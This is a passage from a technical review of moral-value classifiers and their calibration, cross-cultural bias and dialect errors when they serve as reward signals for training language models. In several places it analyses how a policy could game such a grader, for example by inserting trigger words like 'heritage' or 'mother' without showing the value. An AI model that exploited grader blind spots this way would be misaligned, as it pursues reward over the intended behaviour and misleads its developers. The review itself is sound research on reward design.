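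| Brazilian Instagram comments | 0.62 / 0.31 | 0.54 / 0.24 | 0.78 / 0.36 | 0.82 / 0.38 |

CHARM and Mformer both learned from the sources in the top three rows, and CHARM now beats Mformer in every row except tweets. In the other five rows, CHARM and MoVa score about the same. Small gaps there mean little, because there are only 132 scenarios and 320 debate arguments, and CHARM's F1 on them varied by 0.05 to 0.08 when Fu and Rizoiu split the data differently. GPT-4o mini dates from 2024, so a developer who prompts a current model would probably get better results than those in MoVa's column.

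CHARM adapts an 8-billion-parameter language model and learns from words that people highlighted as evidence for a label. It also uses scores from a word list covering seven kinds of cooperation, such as family ties and reciprocity, and an estimate of whether the text is hate speech. Removing the word list lowered F1 from 0.54 to 0.43 on debate arguments and from 0.67 to 0.50 on the scenarios, though AUC on both sets of rules of thumb rose by 0.02. Relying on the word list is a risk for a grader because a policy can learn to use the listed words.

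A classifier with a good AUC can also perform poorly at the top of its ranking, which is the part that training rewards. Fu and Rizoiu had three people label 100 tweets about COVID-19 without seeing CHARM's scores. For each true case, they then computed the share of texts ranked at least as high that were true cases. The mean of these shares is the *average precision*. CHARM's AUC was 0.84, but its average precision was 0.56. Harm and betrayal had the same AUC, 0.71, but average precision was 0.64 for harm, with 37 true cases, and 0.14 for betrayal, with six. Six cases are too few for a firm estimate, but low average precision is expected for a rare value.

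### Schwartz values

Scores for the 19 Schwartz values are much lower, mainly because most values are rare and many sentences express them indirectly. The standard measure is macro-F1, the average F1 over the 19 values, calculated on 14,569 English test sentences from the ValueEval'24 corpus. The best English entry in the 2024 competition scored about 0.28. The other rows come from 2026 studies, which used slightly different encoders.

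| System | Macro-F1 |
|---|---|
| Best English competition entry, 2024 | about 0.28 |
| Encoder, cut-off 0.5 | 0.282 |
| Same encoder, tuned cut-off | 0.315 |
| Encoder behind a gate for "any value present", tuned cut-off | 0.302 |
| Encoder given the full document and notes on the values | 0.314 |
| Three encoders averaged, tuned cut-off | 0.332 |
| Best zero-shot prompted model, with notes on the values | 0.241 |

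Tuning the cut-off gave the largest gain and took the least work. In *Human Values in a Single Sentence*, Yeste and Rosso tried a range of cut-offs on validation data and chose about 0.30 for all 19 values, because at 0.5 the encoder almost never predicted the rare values. Tuning also raised the score of a second type of encoder from 0.267 to 0.309. Extra inputs, such as word-list counts and topics, added at most 0.005 on average, which is no more than the variation between training runs.

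Gating, in which a separate classifier first decides whether a sentence expresses any value, did not help. If the gate finds none, every value's score becomes zero, so the rest of the system cannot recover a value the gate missed. Yeste and Rosso's gate reached an F1 of 0.73, only 0.06 above what a gate would reach if it labeled every sentence as expressing a value, since 50.8% of the test sentences do.

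Yeste and Rosso (*Do Schwartz Higher-Order Values Help Sentence-Level Human Value Detection?*, 2026) put the same kind of gate in front of classifiers for broad groups of values. For growth and self-protection, validation macro-F1 rose from 0.58 to 0.77 among sentences that passed the gate, but it stayed at 0.58 on the full test set. The apparent gain came from leaving sentences out of the evaluation. Tuned cut-offs were also less reliable for these groups. According to the abstract, tuning raised the score for one pair from 0.41 to 0.57, but tuning alone reached 0.43, and the rest of the increase required extra features. For openness to change and conservation, tuning lowered the score from 0.42 to 0.38.

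In *More Context, Larger Models, or Moral Knowledge?*, Yeste and Rosso (2026) tested whether more text or a bigger model helps. Giving encoders the whole document instead of a single sentence raised macro-F1 from 0.260 to 0.285 for a 184-million-parameter model and from 0.242 to 0.280 for a 435-million-parameter one. Prompted models did worse with the whole document, and Qwen2.5-72B fell from 0.215 to 0.171. Size made little difference, since the best result from a 123-billion-parameter model was only 0.02 above that of a 12-billion-parameter one. The prompted models, all from 2024 or early 2025, had seen no labelled examples, whereas the encoders had learned from 44,758. The comparison therefore shows the benefit of labelled examples more than the limits of prompting. Prompt wording also matters. In the single-sentence study, one 8-billion-parameter model's validation score ranged from 0.087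 to 0.177 across four prompt styles.

Adding two short notes from a collection of value definitions, guidelines and contrasts to the input raised every model's score, by 0.013 to 0.030. The smaller encoder improved almost as much with randomly chosen notes as with relevant ones, so it probably benefited from learning the definitions in general. The notes can also cause errors. In one article, a commissioner conceded that the handling of irregular arrivals must improve. Annotators labelled this as conformity to rules. When given notes on societal security, the encoder added that value, apparently mistaking the topic for the value.

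The Schwartz circle can also guide the choice of labels. In *Beyond Independent Labels*, Yeste and Rosso took an encoder's probability *p*ₖ and tuned cut-off *τ*ₖ for each value and chose the set of labels (*y*ₖ = 1 for a label in the set, 0 otherwise) that maximises

$$\sum_k y_k\big[\operatorname{logit}(p_k)-\operatorname{logit}(\tau_k)\big]+\sum_{i<j}y_i y_j\,(0.1\,N_{ij}-0.2\,O_{ij})$$

where logit(*p*) is log(*p*/(1 − *p*)). *N* is positive for values within two steps of each other on the circle, and *O* is 1 for values at least eight steps apart. With a cut-off of 0.30, a value at 0.33 loses its label if the set includes a better-supported opposite value, while one at 0.35 keeps it. The method changed the labels of only 2.45% of sentences. The sets fitted the theory slightly better, which did not happen with a random ordering of the circle, but macro-F1 barely moved, from 0.2934 to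 0.2943. A reward based on the probability of a single value would not change at all.

### Which values classifiers confuse

*Which Values Do LLMs Confuse?* gives the most detailed evidence. Twenty prompted models chose one of ten Schwartz values for each of the 1,000 Russian texts on which pairs of annotators had agreed 62.4% of the time. The models matched the reference label 68.3% of the time and included it in their top three 89.2% of the time. Neighbouring values on the circle accounted for 50.9% of the errors, against 24.4% if each model had distributed its wrong answers at random. Most of the common confusions run mainly one way:

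| Reference value | Wrong answer | How often | Reverse error |
|---|---|---|---|
| Universalism | Benevolence | 29.5% | 2.9% |
| Stimulation | Hedonism | 18.2% | 14.5% |
| Conformity | Security | 16.5% | 1.9% |
| Tradition | Conformity | 13.7% | 2.3% |

The direction of these errors matters when the classifier supplies a reward. A typical model from this panel, used to grade benevolence, would often reward a demand for equal access to healthcare as if it were kindness to somebody close. If it graded universalism, it would miss more than half of the real cases (the models found only 47.5%). The policy would then get most of its reward from the few phrasings the grader detects.

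The reference labels came from two other language models. The researchers kept only the texts on which those two agreed, about a third of those both had labelled, and these are probably easier to classify than average. The best model tested, Gemma-4-26B, matched the reference labels 85.9% of the time, compared with 78.1% for the human annotators, but part of its lead may reflect tendencies that language models share. The findings about confusions are better supported, because all eight that recurred across models remained when the researchers kept only the 611 texts whose labels both human annotators had confirmed.

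Individual models differ greatly in which values they confuse. Qwen2.5-Coder-14B labelled 80% of the universalism texts as benevolence. SOLAR-10.7B labelled 71% of the hedonism texts as stimulation, while Granite-3.3-8B labelled 66% of the stimulation texts as hedonism. Models from the same family were no more alike in their errors than models from different families, so a developer can't infer which values a grader will confuse from the errors of a related model.

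Trained encoders also tend to confuse neighbouring values, but the pattern is less clear. In the single-sentence study, it appeared only after Yeste and Rosso adjusted for how common each value is. The ten most easily confused pairs were then 3.3 steps apart on average, compared with 5.0 expected by chance.

How well the encoder detected a value also depended on vocabulary. It did best on *universalism: nature*, with an F1 of 0.578, and *tradition*, with 0.466, though each appears in 2% of sentences or fewer. *Self-direction: action* is more common, at 3.5%, but scored only 0.218. Yeste and Rosso attribute the difference to distinctive words such as "climate" and "heritage", which *self-direction: action* lacks. The values the encoder detects best may therefore also be the easiest to fake, since a policy can use the word "heritage" without showing any respect for tradition.

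### From one human source to another

A classifier is usually less accurate on text from a source it was not trained on. Fu and Rizoiu measured this by leaving one source at a time out of CHARM's training data.

| Source left out | AUC on that source | F1 on that source |
|---|---|---|
| Tweets | 0.87 → 0.55 | 0.72 → 0.51 |
| Reddit comments | 0.91 → 0.55 | 0.72 → 0.38 |
| News | 0.83 → 0.52 | 0.55 → 0.43 |

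An AUC of 0.52 on news is barely better than guessing, but the change of source can't explain the whole drop. Leaving news out of the training data also lowered AUC on tweets from 0.87 to 0.70, although the tweets were still included, so losing a large share of the examples must have weakened the classifier in general. The full version of CHARM reached 0.87 on debate arguments, a source that was not in its training data. Sources also differ in labelling, and an unmarked news sentence may express a foundation that no annotator was assigned to look for.

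On new text, ranking holds up better than yes-or-no answers. CHARM's average AUC falls from 0.87 on the three familiar sources in the table to 0.82 on the five new ones, while its average F1 falls from 0.66 to 0.51. Some of the fall in F1 reflects how rarely the values appear rather than worse recognition. Yeste and Rosso found a macro-F1 of 0.254 on ValueEval sentences originally in English and 0.320 on machine-translated ones, but the gap disappeared once they compared samples with similar numbers of values per sentence. They left testing Schwartz encoders on a different corpus to future work.

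### From human text to model-written text

None of these evaluations measures accuracy on text that a language model wrote, which is what a classifier scores when it is used as a training reward. The closest test uses rules of thumb about chatbot dialogue, on which CHARM has its lowest AUC, 0.73. But crowdworkers wrote those rules, which average about ten tokens and don't resemble a chatbot's replies. How much accuracy these detectors lose between human text and a policy's replies is therefore unknown.

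Fu and Rizoiu set CHARM's maximum input at 128 tokens, roughly 100 English words, and Preniqi and colleagues set MoralBERT's at 150 tokens. A developer who kept those settings would grade only the start of a long reply. If a reply to an exhausted daughter opened with sympathy and three paragraphs later advised her to stop her mother's blood pressure tablets, the grade would reflect the sympathy but not the advice.

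The comparisons also become harder in training. AUC compares texts on different subjects, so a classifier can raise its score a lot by recognising that a tweet about a hurricane is more likely to involve care than one about an election. GRPO compares replies to the same prompt, which share a subject, so the grader has to separate them by what they say about it. An AUC of 0.87 across a mixed corpus does not show that a grader can do this.

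### Cut-offs and probabilities as rewards

A cut-off that maximises F1 can be far too lenient for a reward. F1 equals 2*T*/(*A* + *P*), where *T* is the number of correct yes answers, *A* the number of all yes answers and *P* the number of texts that have the value. Answering yes to one more text, which has the value with probability *p*, adds 2*p* to the numerator on average and 1 to the denominator. This raises F1 whenever *p* is greater than half the current F1. To maximise F1, a classifier whose best F1 is 0.32 should therefore answer yes at any probability above 0.16. If those yes answers are the reward, the policy gets full reward even for texts just above the cut-off, which probably lack the value.

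In their study of broad groups, Yeste and Rosso used a different rule. They chose the cut-off with the highest recall among those that kept precision at 0.40 or more on validation data. Up to 60% of the yes answers could therefore be wrong before training began.

Whether the classifier outputs a probability or a yes or no also changes what the policy learns. The table shows the GRPO advantages for four invented replies to one prompt.

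| Care score | Raw score as reward | Yes above 0.30 | Yes above 0.90 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.29 | −0.92 | −1.73 | −0.58 |
| 0.31 | −0.85 | 0.58 | −0.58 |
| 0.60 | 0.23 | 0.58 | −0.58 |
| 0.95 | 1.54 | 0.58 | 1.73 |

With a cut-off of 0.30, the replies at 0.31 and 0.95 get the same reward, while the worst reply, only 0.02 below the next one, gets none. Once every reply to a prompt clears the cut-off, all the advantages are zero and the policy can't earn any more reward on that prompt. Training then ignores real differences in quality, but the policy also has no incentive to push the score to an extreme. A high cut-off rewards fewer borderline replies, but early in training most groups may contain no reply that reaches it.

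The raw score rewards improvement across its whole range, which helps if higher scores mean more care but does harm if they only mean more of the words the classifier scores highly. Tuning the cut-off raised macro-F1 from 0.282 to 0.315 without changing any probability, so it does not improve a grader that uses the raw score. Yeste and Rosso call this tuning "calibration", but it does not make predictions with a score of 0.8 correct 80% of the time.

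Some training methods distort a classifier's probabilities. Preniqi and colleagues weighted labels in inverse proportion to their frequency, so that rare labels counted more in training. For a value found in 2% of the training texts, this multiplies the odds by 49. A classifier that fitted the weighted data perfectly would therefore give a score of about 0.92 to a text with only a 20% chance of having the value. The order of the texts would stay the same, but the reward would treat that text as almost certain to have the value.

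When a prompted model returns only a list of values, as in the Schwartz studies, the developer has no probability to use. Asking the model several times and averaging its answers gives a graded score, but that score measures consistency rather than accuracy, since a model that mistakes universalism for benevolence may do so every time.

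## Errors that differ by culture, language and dialect

A classifier's average accuracy can hide its failure on a group of texts. Skórski (2026), in *Moral Semantics Survive Machine Translation*, trained simple classifiers on the Moral Foundations Twitter Corpus. The classifier for care had an AUC of 0.85 over the whole corpus, but only 0.51, barely better than guessing, on the tweets from a hate speech dataset, many of them in African-American English. Skórski attributes this to weak moral content in hate speech, so dialect may not be the cause.

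### Calibration within a group

A classifier is calibrated within a group if, among the group's texts that it scores *s*, a fraction *s* carry the label:

$$P(Y=1 \mid S=s,\ G=g) = s$$

Here *Y* is 1 if the text has the value, *S* is the score and *G* is the group. A group can be all texts in one language or dialect. Because people disagree about labels, it can also be the judgements of one set of readers.

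Calibration can fail because a group expresses the value in different words from those in the training data. A classifier that learned to recognize care from American tweets may give a low score to a proverb about feeding one's parents, even if everybody who knows the proverb sees care in it.

A classifier can also fail because the group defines the category differently. Suppose the chatbot advises the exhausted daughter to move her mother into a nursing home. Some readers will see care in this and others will see a daughter neglecting her duty to a parent, so no single score can be right for both.

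Even if two groups use the same words and categories, the value may be more common in one group than in the other. Suppose a classifier has a recall of 0.8, wrongly flags 10% of texts that lack the value, and is applied to 1,000 texts from each group.

| | Value in 20% of texts | Value in 5% of texts |
|---|---|---|
| Texts with the value | 200 | 50 |
| Correct yes answers | 160 | 40 |
| False positives | 80 | 95 |
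| Precision | 67% | 30% |

The two groups together have 375 yes answers, of which 200 are correct. A classifier that gave all of them a score of 0.53 would look well calibrated on the combined data but would be underconfident in the first group and badly overconfident in the second.

Real collections differ even more. In the labels Skórski used, where a tweet counts as positive if any annotator marked it, care appears in 61.6% of the All Lives Matter tweets but 11.5% of the hate speech tweets. Sanctity ranges from 9.0% of tweets about the Baltimore protests to 52.8% of those about MeToo. These differences are between topics, but the same arithmetic applies when a classifier is used across cultures.

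A difference in frequency is the easiest of these problems to correct. If the classifier was calibrated where the value appears in 20% of texts and is used where it appears in 5%, the developer should multiply its odds by (0.05/0.95) ÷ (0.20/0.80), or about 0.21. A score of 0.8, which means odds of 4 to 1, then becomes 0.46. However, the developer has to know the new frequency, and training keeps changing it.

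When a classifier is used as a reward, differences in wording do more harm than differences in frequency. GRPO usually compares replies in the same language, so correcting for frequency would leave their order unchanged. But if the classifier detects care in one phrasing and misses it in another, it scores two equally caring replies differently, and the policy learns the phrasing that the classifier detects. Where readers disagree about what belongs in the category, rescaling can't help, because the developer first has to decide whose label the score should predict.

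### Whether cultures share the categories

Most of the evidence on this comes from questionnaires. Psychologists ask people in many countries how far they agree with statements such as "I think obedience to parents is an important virtue", then test for *measurement invariance*, which holds if people with the same level of a moral concern, or "foundation", give the same answers wherever they live. A weak version requires only that the answers cluster into the same foundations everywhere. A stricter version requires each statement to reflect its foundation equally strongly in every country. Comparing national averages also requires that people in one country don't agree with a statement more readily than people elsewhere for reasons unrelated to the foundation.

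In *Morality Beyond the WEIRD*, Atari, Haidt and colleagues (2023) wrote the questionnaire that splits fairness into equality and proportionality, and gave it to 3,902 people in 19 countries. (WEIRD stands for Western, educated, industrialized, rich and democratic, which describes the people psychologists have mostly studied.) For each foundation, they calculated the share of starting points that differed between countries, and accepted up to 25%.

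| Foundation | Starting points that differed | Lowest national average (of 5) | Highest national average (of 5) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Care | 5.3% | 3.03, Japan | 4.38, Egypt |
| Proportionality | 11.4% | 3.14, Japan | 4.37, Egypt |
| Authority | 16.7% | 2.67, Japan | 4.21, Nigeria |
| Equality | 21.9% | 2.27, Japan | 3.56, Egypt |
| Loyalty | 24.6% | 2.66, Japan | 4.42, Egypt |
| Sanctity | 39.5% | 2.51, Ireland | 4.19, Egypt |

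Loyalty barely passes the test, and sanctity fails it. Much of the problem came from Argentina and Chile, and from a statement that compares the human body to a temple. Sanctity is also the foundation whose importance rises most with a country's cultural distance from the United States (a correlation of 0.43, against 0.15 to 0.25 for the others). Among classifiers trained on American text, the one for sanctity is therefore the most likely to make errors in other countries.

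Sanctity scores also differed by religion, averaging 3.94 for Muslims, 3.21 for Christians and 2.45 for people with no religion, a spread almost as wide as the one between countries. The correlation between equality and proportionality is 0.47 in the United Arab Emirates and about zero in Belgium, so a classifier with one output for fairness probably loses more information about Belgian texts than about Emirati ones.

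Moral violations can be very specific. Atari and colleagues describe earlier fieldwork among Brahmins in India, who considered it immoral for a son to cut his hair or eat meat in the ten days after his father's death, because this broke rules about pollution by death. A classifier that learned about sanctity from American tweets would be unlikely to recognize the haircut as a violation.

Groups within one country can also differ. In a 2016 study, Don Davis, Kenneth Rice and colleagues found that Moral Foundations Theory does not replicate well among Black people in the United States. Conservatism was more weakly related to authority and sanctity among Black participants than among white ones. A classifier that treats talk of authority or sanctity as a sign of conservatism would therefore be less reliable for Black writers.

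Other studies support moral foundations theory. *The five-factor model of the moral foundations theory is stable* reports a test of the older questionnaire's short form in 30 societies. The five foundations appeared in both WEIRD and non-WEIRD samples, though some statements reflected them more strongly than others. Zangari and colleagues cite two more supporting studies. A 2011 study found the same five foundations in Eastern and Western samples, and a study in Sweden found that five foundations fit people's answers better than two or three, although the fit was not ideal.

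Atari and colleagues give reasons to discount some of this. The participants in the 2011 study had found a Western academic website and answered in English, so they probably did not represent their regions. According to a separate test of the short form in 27 countries, its scores cannot be validly compared between countries. That result conflicts with the 30-society study less than it seems to, because that study compared two broad blocs, and pooling countries may hide differences within each bloc.

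Both sides therefore accept that particular statements relate to the foundations differently in different places. Something like the five foundations probably exists in many cultures, which is enough for the psychological theory. This is less reassuring for a classifier, because its task is to connect particular statements to foundations.

The questionnaires are indirect evidence about classifiers because they measure which statements people endorse, whereas a text label records which values a reader sees in a text. A reader can recognise an appeal to chastity without valuing chastity. The ten-country test of the refined Schwartz values has the same limitation.

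### Tests across languages

Skórski mainly asked whether moral labels still apply after text is machine-translated. He used Claude Sonnet 4.6 to translate about 50,000 posts from the Twitter and Reddit corpora into Polish, for roughly $200, and gave each translation the label of its English original. He then trained the same kind of classifier on the English and Polish versions and compared the AUCs.

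| Foundation | Reddit: English → Polish | Twitter: English → Polish |
|---|---|---|
| Authority | 0.801 → 0.785 | 0.837 → 0.818 |
| Care | 0.850 → 0.843 | 0.845 → 0.835 |
| Fairness | 0.776 → 0.771 | 0.843 → 0.830 |
| Loyalty | 0.785 → 0.775 | 0.806 → 0.792 |
| Sanctity | 0.766 → 0.765 | 0.813 → 0.802 |

The losses are small, though they reach 0.047 for authority in the All Lives Matter tweets. Claude Sonnet also found no problems in 94.6% of a sample of the translations, but this is a lenient test because the same model made them. Some mistakes affect tone. In one Reddit post, a neutral English phrase about sleeping with somebody became coarse in Polish, which could easily change a reader's moral impression.

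No Pole wrote or labelled any of these posts. The experiment shows that a classifier can predict American annotators' judgements from Polish translations. It doesn't test whether Polish readers would make the same judgements, or how Poles express loyalty when they write for each other. Skórski acknowledges that cultural differences in labelling can't be measured with inherited labels, and suggests that native speakers relabel a sample. Skórski still attributes the larger gap for authority to cultural differences in how Polish speakers express it. The experiment can't establish this, because nuance lost in translation or an encoder that handles Polish less well would produce the same gap.

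Translated word lists raise a similar doubt. *One Model, Many Morals* (2025) translated the extended Moral Foundations Dictionary, which exists only in English and gives each word a probability for each moral foundation, into several languages. Each entry was translated back into English to compare the meanings, and native speakers checked the doubtful cases. This procedure can confirm that a Hindi or Arabic word means "obey", but the word's probability still comes from English-speaking annotators who read English news.

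Fewer studies use text that people wrote in their own language. *Which Values Do LLMs Confuse?* used Russian texts and Russian-speaking annotators, and found errors that distort the overall mix of values the texts express. The set contained equal numbers of texts for each of the ten Schwartz values, but the 20 models underused universalism and tradition, which made up 5.8% and 6.7% of their answers. Conservation values made up 29.9% of the texts but 26.9% of the models' answers, while the share for openness to change was about five percentage points higher in the answers than in the texts. Someone using these models to compare Russian opinion with opinion elsewhere would find Russians more open to change than the labels imply. But the study had no matching English texts, so the models may make the same errors in every language.

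For stance, the closest evidence comes from models' answers to political questions, not from their grades. In *Bias Beyond Borders*, Nadeem, Seth and colleagues (2026) asked language models whether they agreed with statements from the Political Compass Test, a questionnaire about economic and social attitudes, in 33 languages and for 50 countries. The models' answers to equivalent statements differed noticeably between languages. If a prompted stance grader's own opinions affect its grades, they could differ between languages too.

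That inference needs care because translators had adapted the statements to each culture, so the questions were not strictly identical. A classifier also converted each answer into a position on the agree–disagree scale, and if it was less well calibrated in some languages, part of the variation came from its errors.

### Calibrating to people who share values

Parappan and Henao (2026), in *Labels have Human Values*, propose building group calibration into the classifier. Each group consists of individual judgements that reflect a shared perspective, so one annotator can contribute to several groups. A developer can form the groups by clustering the reasons annotators wrote for their labels, by sorting those reasons into an existing scheme such as the ten Schwartz values, or by using annotators' age, ethnicity or location.

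The model adds a learned list of numbers for the relevant group to an encoder's representation of the text. If the judgement belongs to several groups, it adds the average of their lists. The same text can therefore get different probabilities from different perspectives. Training penalises wrong predictions, as usual, but also any difference between a group's share of positive predictions and its share of positive labels. It gives extra weight to the groups whose labels differ most from the overall pattern.

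To test calibration, Parappan and Henao sorted each group's predictions into ten bins by score and fitted a straight line to the observed frequencies. A perfectly calibrated model has a slope of 1 and an offset of 0. A slope below 1 indicates overconfidence. The table gives the slope and offset for three approaches, averaged over the groups.

| Data and groups | Trained on majority labels | Group description added to the input | Parappan and Henao's method |
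|---|---|---|---|
| Everyday situations, ten Schwartz values | 0.42, 0.40 | 0.93, 0.03 | 0.98, 0.02 |
| Chatbot conversations, 14 demographic groups | 0.74, 0.09 | 1.07, −0.01 | 1.02, 0.02 |
| Pairs of chatbot replies, groups by value | 1.13, −0.07 | 1.20, 0.08 | 1.00, 0.00 |

The first figure is poor. On a line with slope 0.42 and offset 0.40, texts scored 0.1 carry the label 44% of the time, and texts scored 0.9 carry it 78% of the time.

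But the comparison with majority labels is uneven, because the other two models are given the perspective behind each judgement. If the situation is telling a friend a white lie, a judgement that cites honesty will almost certainly oppose the lie and one that cites kindness will probably support it, so knowing the value reveals much of the answer. The middle column is the fairer comparison. It already shows most of the improvement for the situations and the conversations, but for the pairs of replies, adding the group description did not improve on majority labels. The chatbot conversations are also better evidence than the everyday situations. Sixty people rated each conversation, whereas GPT-4 generated the values and labels for the situations, so those ten groups divide up one model's judgements.

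A policy's reply comes without an annotator or a written reason, so a developer who uses such a classifier as a reward has to specify the perspective from which to grade the reply, which at least makes the choice visible. Parappan and Henao tested the method mostly on English data and did not train a policy with it. It is unknown whether the classifier would stay calibrated on text from a policy that is learning to raise its score.

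### Dialect and identity in detoxified models

The best measurements of how group-dependent errors reach a language model come from 2021, when two research teams studied *detoxification*, the use of toxicity classifiers to make language models less offensive. A toxicity classifier scores how likely a comment is to be rude or disrespectful enough to drive somebody out of a discussion. Like a value classifier, it learns from people's labels on online text. Both teams examined what else changed when a model was detoxified. Their models were tiny by current standards, and they used the classifiers to filter training data or steer the output, not to provide a reward in reinforcement learning.

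*Detoxifying Language Models Risks Marginalizing Minority Voices* (Xu, Pathak and colleagues, 2021) applied four detoxification methods to GPT-2. The first trained the model further on non-toxic comments. The second, PPLM, used a classifier to adjust the model's internal state as it generated text. The third, GeDi, combined the model's word probabilities with those of a smaller model. The fourth generated ten continuations and kept the one with the lowest toxicity score.

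They then measured perplexity, which is higher when a model predicts a text less well, on three sets of non-toxic tweets. One set was in African-American English (AAE), a variety with its own regular grammar that many Black Americans speak. The second contained the same messages in what researchers call White-Aligned English, and the third mentioned minority identities with words such as "gay" or "Muslim".

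All three sets were harmless, so a good method would have barely affected them. PPLM multiplied perplexity by 2.1 on the White-Aligned tweets and by 4.3 on those that mentioned minorities. GPT-2's perplexity was already about three times as high on AAE as on White-Aligned English before detoxification. This ratio rose to almost 400 as Xu and colleagues increased GeDi's strength. That figure comes from an extreme setting at which the model was of little use, but the gap widened as strength increased for every method they measured this way.

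Crowdworkers noticed the difference too. Xu and colleagues gave each model the first halves of 50 tweets in each variety and asked three people to compare every continuation with one from the original GPT-2. The detoxified models wrote less toxic text but lost more quality on AAE prompts than on White-Aligned ones, mostly by straying from the topic. Workers judged GeDi's continuation more on-topic than GPT-2's half as often for AAE prompts as for White-Aligned ones.

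Xu and colleagues trace the problem to the labels. Crowdworkers who don't know AAE often mistake it for toxic language, and many toxic comments attack minorities, so words for those minorities become associated with toxicity. A classifier learns both patterns, and the detoxified model then avoids the dialect and topics involving those minorities.

Welbl, Glaese and colleagues (2021), in *Challenges in Detoxifying Language Models*, added human ratings of toxicity. They trained a 1.4-billion-parameter model on web pages, then trained others after removing every page that scored above a threshold on Perspective API, a widely used toxicity classifier. The strictest threshold, 0.05, left 22% of the pages. They also tried PPLM and a filter on the output.

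The combined methods nearly eliminated toxicity as measured by Perspective. For harmless prompts, the chance that at least one of 25 continuations scored above 0.5 fell from 44% to 1%. Human raters agreed that toxicity had fallen overall. But after the strongest interventions, they judged most of the continuations that Perspective still scored above 0.75 to be non-toxic. Among the strictly filtered model's texts that scored above 0.5, 30.2% contained the word "gay".

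This pattern follows from the base-rate example. Detoxification makes toxic text rarer, but harmless sentences about gay people still trigger the classifier, so false positives become a larger share of the high scores. Lowering the score further then mostly removes harmless sentences.

Human raters also disagreed with the classifier on dialect. Welbl and colleagues used tweets in both dialects as prompts and compared the original model with the strictly filtered one.

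| | AAE prompts | White-Aligned prompts |
|---|---|---|
| Perspective, original model | 0.72 | 0.59 |
| Perspective, filtered model | 0.22 | 0.14 |
| Human raters, original model | 0.11 | 0.10 |
| Human raters, filtered model | 0.02 | 0.04 |

The Perspective rows give the chance of at least one high score in 25 continuations and the human rows give average toxicity, so only figures from the same source are comparable. Perspective's scores suggest that the models respond more offensively to AAE, both before and after filtering. The human raters found no clear difference. With 100 samples per cell and standard errors of 0.02 to 0.04, they could have missed a small difference, but their ratings don't support the gap in Perspective's scores.

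Filtering with the classifier also worsened the model's predictions of AAE more than its predictions of White-Aligned English, which widened an existing gap. It created a new gap by worsening predictions of text about women more than text about men, which the original model had predicted equally well. Among the ethnic groups tested, predictions worsened most for text about Hispanic Americans, which the original model had predicted best.

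In *Rejected Dialects*, Mire, Aysola and colleagues (2025) looked for the same bias in 17 reward models, the kind of model developers use to train chatbots. They tested the models on 1,843 prompts, each with a better and a worse reply, and then on AAE versions of the same text, made with rules that AAE speakers had checked. All 17 models chose the better reply less often in AAE, by four percentage points on average, and the drop was statistically significant for 12. One model correctly preferred a refusal when the user asked "What is my partner's iPhone PIN?" For the AAE version, "What my partner iPhone PIN?", it preferred the reply that gave a PIN.

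Mire and colleagues also compared scores for the same reply in AAE and mainstream English, much as GRPO compares replies to the same prompt. Even when the prompt was in AAE, every model scored the mainstream English reply higher, by 0.34 to 0.85 standard deviations. Training on such a reward would push a policy to answer AAE speakers in mainstream English.

Clumsy conversion may explain some of this preference. Speakers rated the converted text only moderately natural (3.01 out of 5), and its altered spellings may look like mistakes. The pattern disappeared on 2,365 pairs of texts in which people had written both versions. Six models scored mainstream English significantly higher, nine scored AAE significantly higher, and two showed no significant difference. But those texts were mostly tweets without a prompt, which reward models rarely see, so neither test is conclusive. It is also unclear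 which variety a chatbot should use. Mire and colleagues cite a study in which AAE speakers found a chatbot that used AAE less trustworthy than one that used standard English.

The causes of these errors probably apply to value classifiers too. The moral foundations corpora also consist of social media posts. Annotators who misread AAE as rude may well misread it as disrespectful of authority or as degrading. Classifiers could also learn to associate words for minorities with fairness or harm, because people often mention those groups when they discuss discrimination.

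Errors in value classifiers may affect training differently from errors in toxicity classifiers, because training penalizes toxicity but rewards a high value score. False positives for toxicity push the model away from a dialect or topic, while with a care reward, false negatives do this. If the classifier misses care in AAE, the policy learns to express care in mainstream English. False positives for a value encourage the policy to produce more of whatever triggers them, so a fairness classifier that responds to the word "gay" could teach a chatbot to bring up gay people where they have no relevance. The human-written pairs that Mire and colleagues used would allow a first test, since a value classifier should give both versions of a message about the same score.

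## Moral classifiers built into training

Researchers have used moral classifiers in training despite these errors, mainly because the usual reward leaves its values implicit. Standard training on human preferences starts from people's choices between pairs of replies, without their reasons. Someone who picks the warm reply to the exhausted daughter may care about kindness, good manners or short sentences, and the reward model combines all of these into one number. In *Moral Alignment for LLM Agents*, Tennant, Hailes and Musolesi (2025) object that the values in such a reward model never become explicit to the people overseeing it. They add that preference data are expensive and that the resulting values depend on who the raters were.

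A named classifier gives a developer more control. Anyone with access to it can read its definition and its labelled examples, and count its errors on a test set. A developer who wants more care and less deference can also change the weights in a combined reward such as

$$r = w_{\text{care}}\,r_{\text{care}} + w_{\text{authority}}\,r_{\text{authority}}$$

Williams (2024), in *Multi-objective Reinforcement learning from AI Feedback*, tested a related design that used a separate preference model for each principle and combined their scores into one PPO reward. This design did better than standard training on AI feedback, and the formula for combining the scores made little difference.

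A classifier's name describes only what its developer intended it to measure. If a classifier called "care" responds mostly to the word "mother", a developer who raises its weight in the training reward is mostly rewarding the use of that word.

A program can score some values from the moves in a game, so they need no classifier. Tennant and colleagues trained a 2-billion-parameter language model on the repeated prisoner's dilemma, in which two players each choose to cooperate or defect. Both get 3 points if they cooperate and 1 if they defect. If only one defects, the defector gets 4 and the other player gets 0. One reward, based on duty, was a penalty of 3 for defecting against a player who had cooperated in the previous round. Another, based on utilitarianism, was the sum of both players' points.

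The model trained on the duty almost never broke it. It also tended to cooperate in general, which the rule didn't require. The utilitarian model learned to cooperate whatever its opponent did, and it kept cooperating in another game where defecting gives the higher total payoff. Even a reward with no measurement error can therefore produce a habit that matches the value only in the training game. The method also needs a table of payoffs, and no such table exists for the replies to the exhausted daughter.

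### A classifier that vetoes actions

In *What Would Jiminy Cricket Do?* (2021), Hendrycks, Mazeika and colleagues used a moral classifier in training agents to play text adventures. Their test suite, Jiminy Cricket, contains 25 Infocom games in which the player reads descriptions and types commands such as "open door". The games award points for progress, whether or not the action is moral, and one gives three points for crushing a lizard. Annotators spent six months working through more than 400,000 lines of source code, marking every morally relevant event and grading its seriousness from 1 (such as trespassing) to 3 (such as murder). By their labels, 17.2% of the actions that earn points in expert walkthroughs are immoral.

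The agent has two parts. A small language model, GPT-2, proposes commands, and a second network estimates each command's *Q-value*, the total game reward the agent can expect after choosing it. Hendrycks and colleagues lowered this estimate for any command that the classifier flagged:

$$Q'(c,a) = Q(c,a) - \gamma\,\mathbf{1}\big[f(a) > \tau\big]$$

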